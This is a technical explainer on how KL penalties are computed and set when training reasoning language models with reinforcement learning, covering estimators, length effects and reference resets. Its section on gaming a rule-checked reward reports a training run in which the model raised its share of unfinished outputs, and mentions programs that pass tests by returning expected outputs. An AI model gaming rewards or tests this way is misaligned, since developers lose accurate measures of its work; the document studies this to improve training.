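# KL penalties on long reasoning traces: whether to anchor tokens, steps, episodes or answers

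## How a KL penalty is computed on a reasoning trace

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as its probabilities move away from those of a second model, usually an earlier copy of itself. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers first relied on the penalty when training chat models on human preferences, then applied it to reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering a question. The formula is the same, but its effect depends heavily on the length of the text, and most of what a reasoning model writes is not graded.

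The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for diverging from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint from which training started. A reasoning model first writes a *trace* $z$, which contains its working, and then a *final answer* $y$, the part that is graded. An *episode* $o = (z, y)$ is the complete output.

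*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, made this division explicit with a template that puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. For mathematics problems, a program compared the answer with a known solution and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran test cases. A reward that a rule or program computes without a learned judge is called a *verifiable reward*. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, received only one other reward, for using the tags correctly. Only the KL penalty depended directly on the content of the trace.

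### The objective

With $R(x,o)$ for the reward, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,o)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Preference training needed the second term because its reward came from a learned model of human judgement, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as at best a proxy, and a policy that pursues a proxy hard enough finds outputs that score well and are bad. The penalty kept completions plausible under the reference model and so, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, put it, avoided the degenerate behaviour that comes from over-optimising the reward model.

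KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. KL(policy ‖ reference) is an average over the policy's outputs, which the trainer samples anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the opposite direction would require samples from the reference. KL(policy ‖ reference) penalizes the policy heavily for producing outputs that are improbable under the reference, but only lightly for dropping outputs that the reference would produce. If a policy drops half of the reference's outputs, by probability, and keeps the other half in proportion, the penalty for the entire episode is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

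### From the episode to the token

The KL term in the objective compares distributions over complete episodes. No trainer could enumerate those, but a language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an episode is a product of next-token probabilities, and the logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t|x,o_{<t})}.$$

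Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the length. Now average both sides over episodes that the policy writes. The left side becomes the episode-level KL, by definition. On the right, take the term for position $t$, hold the earlier tokens fixed, and average over the next token only. That gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix, which is the token-level KL. Averaging over prefixes then yields

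$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(o|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,o_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,o_{<t})\big)\right].$$

This is the chain rule, and it holds exactly. Brown and colleagues use it to reconcile two formulations of the same training problem. The first treats the prompt as a state and the whole completion as a single action. The second treats each partial completion as a state and each token as an action, with a small penalty at every step. If later penalties are not discounted, the two formulations give the same total.

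The policy generates all the prefixes in the formula, and the reference model only scores them. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a trace. If the policy gives the first Chinese token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, that token has a log-ratio of log 500, or about 6.2 nats. The tokens after it may add very little to the penalty, because the reference also gives Chinese a high probability once the prefix contains Chinese. The sum of token-level terms therefore compares how likely each token is under the two models given the text before it, so a large change in the character of the text can add little to the penalty if it happens in one place.

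### What the trainer computes

Exact computation of the episode-level KL between two language models is intractable, as the abstract of *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes. A single token-level term is within reach, since it is a sum over the vocabulary, but that sum has to run at every position of every sampled output. Trainers commonly look only at the token that the policy actually wrote and estimate the divergence from its two probabilities. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token, the two usual estimators are

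$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = r - \log r - 1.$$

Both names come from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. The first estimator is the log-ratio, $-\log r$, where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. It is correct on average but goes negative whenever the reference gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. The second adds $r - 1$, which averages zero under the policy, so the mean stays the same. The result is never negative because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

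For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, and the policy gives each probability 0.5 while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the true divergence is 0.0204 nats. If the policy writes the first token, $k_1$ is 0.223 and $k_3$ is 0.023. If it writes the second, $k_1$ is −0.182 and $k_3$ is 0.018. Both estimators average 0.0204, but the $k_1$ values are about ten times the true divergence in magnitude. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions and a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, $k_3$ had only a small advantage (1.7 times against 2).

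Schulman cautiously claimed that $k_3$ is a better estimator than $k_1$, but Liu and colleagues dispute this. $k_3$ behaves well while the policy and reference distributions are close. But when the policy samples a token to which it gives probability 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, $k_1$ is −6.2 and $k_3$ is about 493. The average of $k_3$ remains correct only because such tokens are rare, and only if the tokens are sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reweights $k_3$ because its tokens are sampled from a slightly older copy of the policy.

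### In the reward or in the loss

Having an estimate, the trainer must put it somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm of preference training, subtracts it from the reward token by token. In the notation of *DeepSeekMath* (2024),

$$r_t = r_\varphi(q, o_{\le t}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t|q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t|q,o_{<t})},$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model, $q$ is the prompt, and the second term is $\beta k_1$. The algorithm then treats the charge like any other reward. It adds up what follows each token, so a token early in the output shares the blame for divergence that comes later.

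*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the method that most reasoning recipes have started from, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and scores them against each other. The *advantage* of output $i$ is its reward $R_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar R$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the group's rewards:

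$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Every token in the output gets this same number. GRPO then gives each output a score $S_i$, which is a mean over its $|o_i|$ tokens, and maximises the expected average of these scores across the group:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]\;-\;\underbrace{\beta\,k_3(o_{i,t})}_{\text{the KL penalty}}\Big).$$

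The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the policy's current probability for the token by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy that generated the data. The penalty is a separate term in the loss, outside the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* explains that putting the penalty inside the reward would complicate the calculation of $\hat A$.

When every answer in a group is right, all the verifiable rewards equal 1 and the advantages are zero. If the rewards also include the KL penalty, they differ only in KL, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale those differences up to the size of ordinary advantages. The group would then train the policy only to stay near the reference. Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this but is less accurate, because the gradient of $k_3$ used as a loss only approximates the gradient of the KL divergence, as Liu and colleagues show.

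### Sums, means and length

The factor $1/|o_i|$ in GRPO's formula averages the per-token penalties, whereas PPO sums them, and this changes what the penalty does on a long trace. Both conventions remain in use. The sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* sums the log-ratios over the sequence to measure KL, while *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions in one language from documents in another, divides the sum by the number of tokens.

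If the policy diverges from the reference by only 0.01 nats at each token, about half the divergence in the two-token example above, the total divergence over a 16,000-token trace is 160 nats. The table shows the penalty at this length and two others, for the values of $\beta$ that *DeepSeek-R1* (0.001) and *DeepSeekMath* (0.04) report.

| Length in tokens | Total KL in nats | Summed cost, β = 0.001 | Summed cost, β = 0.04 | Averaged cost, β = 0.001 | Averaged cost, β = 0.04 |
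|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| 16,000 | 160 | 0.16 | 6.4 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| 64,000 | 640 | 0.64 | 25.6 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of at most 1 and the KL averages 0.01 per token. With a summed penalty at $\beta = 0.04$, a correct answer after 16,000 tokens scores −5.4 and a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens scores −0.4, so the policy does better by giving up early. At $\beta = 0.001$ the correct answer scores higher (0.84 against −0.01), but a correct trace still gains 0.08 by being 8,000 tokens shorter. A summed penalty is therefore also a length penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same point against PPO, whose cumulative penalty "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so stop responses from growing. That would have been a serious defect for R1-Zero, whose outputs lengthened steadily as its accuracy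 rose, under a cap of 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek later raised to 65,536.

Averaging the penalty over tokens removes this pressure. In the example, the averaged penalty is the same at every length, and at either coefficient it is tiny beside a reward of 1. That comparison can understate the penalty's influence, because the $1/|o_i|$ factor also shrinks the reward's effect on each token. At any one token, an advantage of roughly 1 in size is weighed against $\beta$ times that token's own divergence, and neither changes with length. So $\beta = 0.04$ can be mild when it multiplies a mean, even though it is far too large when it multiplies a sum over 16,000 tokens.

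Published formulas do not always make clear how the penalty is aggregated over tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* prints GRPO with ratios of whole-output probabilities, no token subscripts and no $1/|o_i|$, and refers to *DeepSeekMath* for the method. The natural reading is that its KL coefficient of 0.001 multiplies a per-token mean, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Taken literally, the printed formula would apply $k_3$ to the whole episode. For an episode with a log-ratio of 160, that gives 159, because $r = e^{-160}$ is negligible. The two readings differ by a factor of about 16,000 for this episode.

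The per-token penalties can also be averaged in more than one way. *DeepSeekMath* averages within each output and then across outputs, so in a group with one output of 1,000 tokens and another of 16,000, each token of the shorter output gets sixteen times the weight of a token in the longer one. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token gets equal weight and long outputs dominate. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO's normalisation but omits the KL term to encourage exploration. If the term were restored, most of the penalty would come from the longest outputs in each group.

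Both a sum and a mean weight answer tokens the same as trace tokens. If a 10-token answer follows the 16,000-token trace, it supplies 10 of 16,010 terms, or 0.06 per cent. Ten tokens is a fair figure for a mathematics problem, where the answer is a number or an expression; a program might run to 500 tokens and supply 3 per cent. Suppose the policy's behaviour on the 10-token answer changes drastically, to a KL of one nat per token, while its behaviour on the trace stays the same. The mean over the episode rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0106 nats, so anyone watching the KL curve during training would miss the change. The answer terms also measure only how the policy writes an answer after a particular trace, not how often it reaches each answer across all traces.

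### Two things called KL

GRPO's formula contains two older models, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and papers use "KL" for distance from either. An *anchor* penalizes or limits the policy's distance from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, across many updates. A *trust region* limits how far an update moves the policy from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy that generated the data. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so each round of samples is used for several updates, but data from a model that differs too much from the current policy gives unreliable gradients. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each, so by the last batch the policy was 15 updates away from the model that generated the data.

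GRPO uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves from the previous one. When an output has a positive advantage, the incentive to make a token more probable disappears once $\rho$ passes $1 + \varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues write out a version of PPO with two KL terms, one to the previous policy (the trust region) and one to the base model (the anchor). Unlike in some other papers, $\beta$ is the trust region's coefficient, and the anchor's is $\tau$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also limits movement from both models. It keeps a $k_3$ penalty towards the reference, and separately it discards outputs with negative advantage when the average log-ratio between the data-generating copy and the current policy exceeds a threshold.

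*Distill Where the Student Goes* calls its penalty a "local trust region", but the penalty is an anchor because it ties the policy to a frozen teacher model. A trust region moves with the policy, so it limits each update but not the total distance the policy can travel over a long run such as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. An anchor to a fixed model limits the total distance but does not by itself prevent a single very large update. A trainer can loosen either one alone. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 proper, DeepSeek kept the anchor's coefficient at 0.001 but set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts and means the lower limit never applies. The two are hard to distinguish only when the trainer periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps.

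By the chain rule, a KL penalty summed over tokens equals, in expectation, a penalty on the whole episode. A trainer who sums the per-token terms therefore keeps the entire output close to the reference model, including the reasoning, even if only the answer matters. The alternatives are to drop the penalty, weaken it, concentrate it on certain tokens or steps, apply it to the episode as a unit, or apply it to the distribution of final answers. The choice remains in dispute and depends on the penalty's purpose. If the worry is that the policy will exploit a flawed reward, constraining the trace may help little when a program checks the answer, because the program leaves less to exploit than a learned judge. If the worry is that training will collapse or the trace will become unreadable, the penalty should apply to the trace.

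## The case for removing the penalty

*DAPO*, the March 2025 report in which ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced their variant of GRPO, omits the KL term from its objective because training for reasoning differs from training on human preferences. Preference training usually starts from a model that already works, and aims to adjust its behaviour without moving it far from its initial state. Training for reasoning may start from a model that fails at the task, and a policy that learns to write long traces can end up far from its initial state. *DAPO* therefore argues that the restriction is unnecessary.

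The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored close to zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and the trained policy scored 50 per cent. An improvement that large requires the model to write differently, which a KL penalty discourages, so the result makes the argument for removing the penalty plausible.

The type of reward matters too. The penalty was originally meant to prevent *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a flawed reward, when the reward came from a learned model. *DAPO* replaces the learned model with a rule that returns 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and −1 otherwise. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that a minimal rule of this kind "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". If they are right, the penalty is no longer needed for its original purpose when such a rule supplies the reward.

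Hu and colleagues also object that the penalty limits exploration, which is when the policy tries kinds of output it rarely produces. *Learning When to Think* (2026), for example, trains a model to choose how much to reason, so the model has to try answering at once or stopping a trace early. The starting checkpoint learned by imitating a stronger model and rarely does either, so a penalty for departing from it would discourage the attempts that training needs.

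The penalty also requires keeping a second model, the reference, in memory and running it over every sampled token. At two bytes per weight, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, reports dropping the penalty because the two H100 processors available could not hold both the policy and a reference.

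### Training with and without the penalty

*DAPO* reports no test of its argument for removing the penalty. Its results table starts with plain GRPO at 30 per cent on AIME 2024 and adds five techniques, one at a time, to reach 50 per cent, but removing the penalty is not one of them. The direct evidence comes from Hu and colleagues and the Skywork-OR1 team.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL term in either the reward or the loss. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024 and 92.2 on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek had reached 47.0 and 91.6 by applying its R1-Zero recipe to the same base model, in about ten times as many steps. In a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty limited the growth in response length. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), who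 surveyed attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, take this as a sign that large-scale training may not need the penalty. Hu and colleagues published the comparison as training curves without stating the penalty's coefficient, β, so it does not show whether a weaker penalty would have had the same effect.

A summed penalty could produce this result by itself, since it also penalizes length. Shorter outputs are not necessarily worse, either. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Its average response length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same.

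He et al. describe their KL experiment more fully. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs, and used it as the reference. After a first stage with β = 0.001, they continued from the resulting checkpoint in two runs, one with β still at 0.001 and the other with β set to 0. The other settings matched, including a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 16 outputs per prompt. With the penalty on, the policy's divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, undoing much of the first stage's movement. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over eight samples per problem, then levelled off. They show both results as curves without final scores. They set β to 0 for all their released models, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 70.2 on AIME 2024, though that score reflects the whole training recipe, not just the choice of β.

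This is good evidence that the penalty hurt in that run. It is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because it covers one coefficient, one model and one fixed reference. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a policy kept improving with the same coefficient, but DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference. Developers may also have incorrectly implemented some of the penalties they tested in 2025.

Group scoring can strengthen the KL penalty even when its coefficient is fixed. When every output for a prompt earns the same reward, only the KL term in the loss still acts on the policy. This happens more often as the policy learns to solve more prompts. He et al. discard these groups of outputs to keep the relative weight of the KL loss from rising.

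### What published recipes do

Zhang and colleagues list Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as three more recipes that omit the KL term, although their survey's formula for Dr. GRPO includes it. Dr. GRPO also removes two of GRPO's normalisation factors. Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep the term and also report substantial gains. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, keeps a KL penalty in its experiments on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

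| Recipe | Date | KL setting | Reason reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | March 2025 | None | The policy can move far from its start | *DAPO* |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | None | Exploration, memory and compute | Hu and colleagues |
| Dr. GRPO | 2025 | None | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| SRPO | 2025 | None | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiMo | 2025 | None | – | Zhang and colleagues |
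| Light-R1 | 2025 | Kept | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Logic-RL | 2025 | Kept | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Skywork-OR1 | 2025 | None | The penalty held back test scores | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Varies by domain; weak or none can suit mathematics | Domains benefit from different strengths | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| GSM8K experiments | April 2026 | 0.001 | – | *Target Policy Optimization* |
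| Aryabhata 2 | May 2026 | None | Memory | *Aryabhata 2* |
| Adaptive reasoning | August 2026 | None | Exploration | *Learning When to Think* |

These recipes differ in so many ways that comparing their scores reveals little about the penalty's effect. The two most similar projects both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which scores 69.7 on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues trained it without a penalty and reached 75.2 on AIME 2024 and 60.0 on AIME 2025. The Light-R1 team first fine-tuned it on further examples, then ran reinforcement learning with the penalty, and reached 74.0 and 60.2, according to Zhang and colleagues. Because the two teams also used different data and algorithms, this comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect, but it gives no sign that keeping the penalty limited how high the model could score.

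*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength of KL penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. It gives no coefficients or scores for this finding and does not name the domains that need a stronger penalty. The difference may come from how outputs were rewarded. DeepSeek trained reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation together in one stage. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, but a generative reward model scored the general tasks against criteria written for each prompt, and the policy could still exploit that model. Most of the evidence for removing the penalty comes from competition mathematics, where exact answers make checking easiest, so it may not transfer to a run that mixes tasks.

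### How far the policy has to move

*DAPO* observes that a long-reasoning policy can diverge significantly from its start. It does not follow that the policy must diverge that far, or that all of the movement helps. The least movement that a given improvement requires is easy to calculate. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and the trained policy solves it 50 per cent of the time. Sorting outputs into right and wrong cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so the episode-level KL on that problem is at least

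$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.6\ \text{nats}.$$

A policy attains this minimum if it shifts probability from the reference's wrong outputs to its right ones and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. At β = 0.001, the penalty on the whole episode would then be 0.0016, while the expected reward rises by 0.49. The 160 nats in the earlier example of a 16,000-token trace are about a hundred times this minimum. Most of that distance would come from changes in wording, length and method that the higher score does not require, though some of them may have helped the policy reach it.

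The calculation assumes that the reference already solves the problem occasionally. Training can also reach solutions that the reference almost never produces, because the policy builds on what it has already learned. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual moves, and the reference makes each one with probability 1 in 100 after the moves before it. A policy that always makes all ten is at least 46 nats from the reference. The penalty is then at least 0.046 at β = 0.001, but at least 1.84 at β = 0.04, which exceeds the entire reward for a correct answer if rewards are 0 or 1. DAPO's argument is therefore much stronger against a heavy penalty than a light one.

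A light penalty may still obstruct training in practice. The same weights produce every output, so an update that makes correct traces more likely also changes the policy in ways that add to the penalty without increasing the reward. The penalty in He and colleagues' experiment had a small coefficient, yet it pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference, a result that the minimum divergence alone does not predict.

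The exploration argument also depends on the coefficient. If the reference answers at once in 1 case out of 1,000, a policy that does so half the time diverges from it by only about 2.8 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.0028 at β = 0.001. Removing the penalty does not guarantee exploration either. He and colleagues trained without a KL term and still saw *entropy collapse*, where the policy becomes nearly deterministic, when they made two or four updates on each batch of samples. *DAPO* reports the same problem with ordinary PPO and GRPO, where some groups of sampled outputs became almost identical. DAPO counters it by raising the upper clipping limit, while He and colleagues add an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a target.

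### Gaming a rule-checked reward

A rule that compares an answer with a known solution leaves little to exploit, but a model can still exploit the way training treats outputs that never reach an answer. In the first stage of one Skywork-OR1 run, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40 per cent of the initial outputs hit the limit before they finished. Such outputs normally receive a reward of 0. He and colleagues tried ignoring them, so that they neither counted towards the group's average nor received an advantage. Accuracy among finished outputs rose, as intended, but the share of unfinished outputs also rose and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork-OR1 report calls this a form of reward hacking. It probably happened because the model was not penalised when a trace heading for a wrong answer ran into the limit. When tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the resulting model was no more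 accurate than one trained in the ordinary way.

Excluding unfinished outputs from the loss does not always backfire. *DAPO* reports that doing so stabilised training and raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36, and *Aryabhata 2* also excludes them. The loophole probably depends on how the trainer computes the advantages of the remaining outputs.

A correct rule can also encourage a habit that does harm elsewhere. The DAPO developers rewrote their training problems so that every answer was an integer, which made answers easy to check. Hu and colleagues found that the released DAPO model tends to answer with an integer even on multiple-choice questions whose options contain none. They report that it scored 16.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, while their own 32-billion-parameter model scored 55.5. Guessing would score about 25. They suspect the integer-only training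 data caused the habit. This is more a failure to generalise than gaming, but the training reward could not detect it. A KL penalty might have missed it too, because trainers compute the penalty on the training prompts, where the answers should be integers.

Rewards in other domains are easier to game. If the reward for a programming task depends on test cases, a program that just returns the expected outputs can pass. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based rewards can fail in corner cases and that additional rewards for correct formatting may also encourage hacking. To handle the corner cases, ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 uses language models to verify answers, which reintroduces a learned judge.

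The premise that rule-checked rewards leave nothing to exploit is therefore too strong, but a KL penalty at the usual strengths would be a weak defence. Suppose the reference model would produce a particular exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit always earns a reward of 1. A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. An episode-level penalty subtracts 0.014 from the reward at β = 0.001 and 0.55 at β = 0.04, so the exploit still earns more on average if honest attempts usually fail. β would have to exceed 0.07 to cancel the whole reward, and fixing the checker is a more direct remedy.

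### What still limits drift when β is zero

Recipes without an anchor restrain the policy in other ways. *DAPO* reports a learning rate of one millionth and clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities at 0.8 and 1.28. Hu and colleagues use the same learning rate for the policy and make only one update on each batch of samples, so the data always come from the current policy. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. Over the 1,200 steps that produced the 32-billion-parameter model, no weight could move by much more than 0.0012. This limits the weights, but small changes to billions of them can still alter the model's behaviour substantially.

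Sampling from the current policy seems to matter more than clipping in these runs. With only one update per batch, the probability ratio is 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. He et al. compared one, two and four updates per batch, all without a KL penalty. Extra updates led to faster entropy collapse and worse test scores, while a single update gave slower but steadier gains. The single-update run continued for 2,700 steps and reached 69.2 per cent on AIME 2024, also without entropy control.

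The choice of algorithm may also matter. When Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, training broke down after about 240 steps, and the model's outputs became repetitive and ran to the length limit. PPO stayed stable. They credit its *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward from a partial output and gave repetitive passages low values. A critic also takes up memory, so PPO may use the space that a trainer saves by dropping the reference model.

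*Target Policy Optimization* reports that training can collapse when the restraints are too weak. Its experiments trained models from scratch and rewarded them only at the end of an output. Without a KL term, GRPO's error rose during training, and a penalty with β = 0.04 prevented the collapse. That penalty was a trust region, because it measured distance from the copy of the model that had generated the samples, and the experiments had no separate reference model. The results therefore support limiting each update, especially when the trainer reuses data, but they do not test whether the policy also needs an anchor to its starting point.

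Limits on single updates still allow large changes over many updates. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by DAPO's full limit of 28 per cent in each round of sampling, it passes 0.5 after 16 rounds. With the more common limit of 20 per cent, it takes 22 rounds.

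## The case for a weak penalty with a reference that is updated

Some recipes keep the token-level penalty but make β small and periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with β = 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy trained for thousands of steps can diverge significantly from its initial reference, and that DeepSeek updates the reference to balance exploration against stability. DeepSeek took the divergence to mean that the reference goes out of date, while *DAPO* concludes from the same observation that the penalty is unnecessary.

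R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps, while the reference was replaced 25 times. A model can therefore improve greatly under a penalty of this kind. The appendix does not compare the schedule with a fixed reference or with no penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty helped.

### How a reset works

ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for unusually long training runs, relies on such *reference resets*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, explains that ProRL addressed a problem where training stalls after a few hundred steps because divergence from a fixed reference builds up until the KL term dominates the objective.

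The survey also gives the coefficient that multiplies each sampled token's gradient. Leaving out the clipping factor, it is

$$\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t|x,o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t|x,o_{<t})}-1\right).$$

A positive coefficient makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Just after a reset, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the fraction is 1 and the penalty has no effect. As training continues, the fraction falls towards 0 for tokens that have become much more likely under the policy, and the second term approaches −β. For tokens that have become much less likely, the fraction rises above 1 and the term becomes positive. Both changes push the policy back towards the reference.

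Under this formula with β = 0.0001, the push against a favoured token never exceeds 0.0001, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. The penalty can still dominate, probably because the reward's pushes partly cancel. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so a habit that all the outputs share gets little net push from the reward, but the penalty opposes it in every output if the reference lacks it. AdamW then divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as far as a large one.

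### What the long runs gained

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's follow-up to ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and later on following instructions. They set β to 0.0001 and divided the training into eight consecutive runs. They made resets mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving, with no fixed schedule. Each reset replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

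The first reset followed instability near the end of the first run. Scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply when the team extended that run, but validation scores kept improving when they reset and resumed with the same settings. They made two more resets during the sixth and seventh runs. Over the whole programme, *Scaling Up RL* reports average gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming, 25.1 per cent in science and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. The logic puzzle figure overstates the improvement in reasoning, because the starting model often put its answers in a box instead of the required tags and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles.

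These gains are hard to attribute to the moving reference because later runs also added data, changed the reward, temporarily doubled the number of outputs per prompt and finally lengthened the outputs. The validation set that guided these decisions included parts of the final benchmarks. The second run gives the cleanest comparison, but its reset changed both the reference and the optimiser.

Resets also have to address two different problems. If the penalty is holding the policy back, a new reference lets it move further. But Liu, Diao and colleagues also reset when divergence from the reference spiked, and in that case a new reference removes the pull towards the old one. If a reset then restores stability, the reason may be that it also cleared the optimiser state.

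They tested the penalty more directly. With plain GRPO and no KL term, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Setting β to 0.0001 reduced the fall, but so did DAPO's higher clipping limit and an entropy bonus like the one He and colleagues used, neither of which needs a reference model. The team also made four updates on each batch of samples, which He and colleagues had linked to faster entropy collapse. A single update per batch might have prevented some of the entropy loss that the penalty was reducing.

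The penalty did not prevent every kind of breakdown either. In the third run, outputs suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team dealt with this by penalising outputs that did not end properly.

### Removing the penalty from Ring-Zero

The best evidence for a weak penalty comes from a much larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with one trillion parameters, without human-written reasoning to imitate. In the first stage they used the $k_3$ estimator with β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps. They doubled the length limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the policy trained against about two references at each length. After 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024.

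Tang and colleagues use an update rule that makes training fast but fragile. It keeps a gradient for every token and only limits the ratio that multiplies it to at most 5, rather than clipping as PPO does, so reasoning tokens that the base model rarely writes can quickly become common. In a comparison of four algorithms on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, a rule of this type raised the reward fastest and was the most prone to entropy collapse. Their batch sizes also imply 16 updates per batch early in training, so some of the data was stale by the time the trainer used it.

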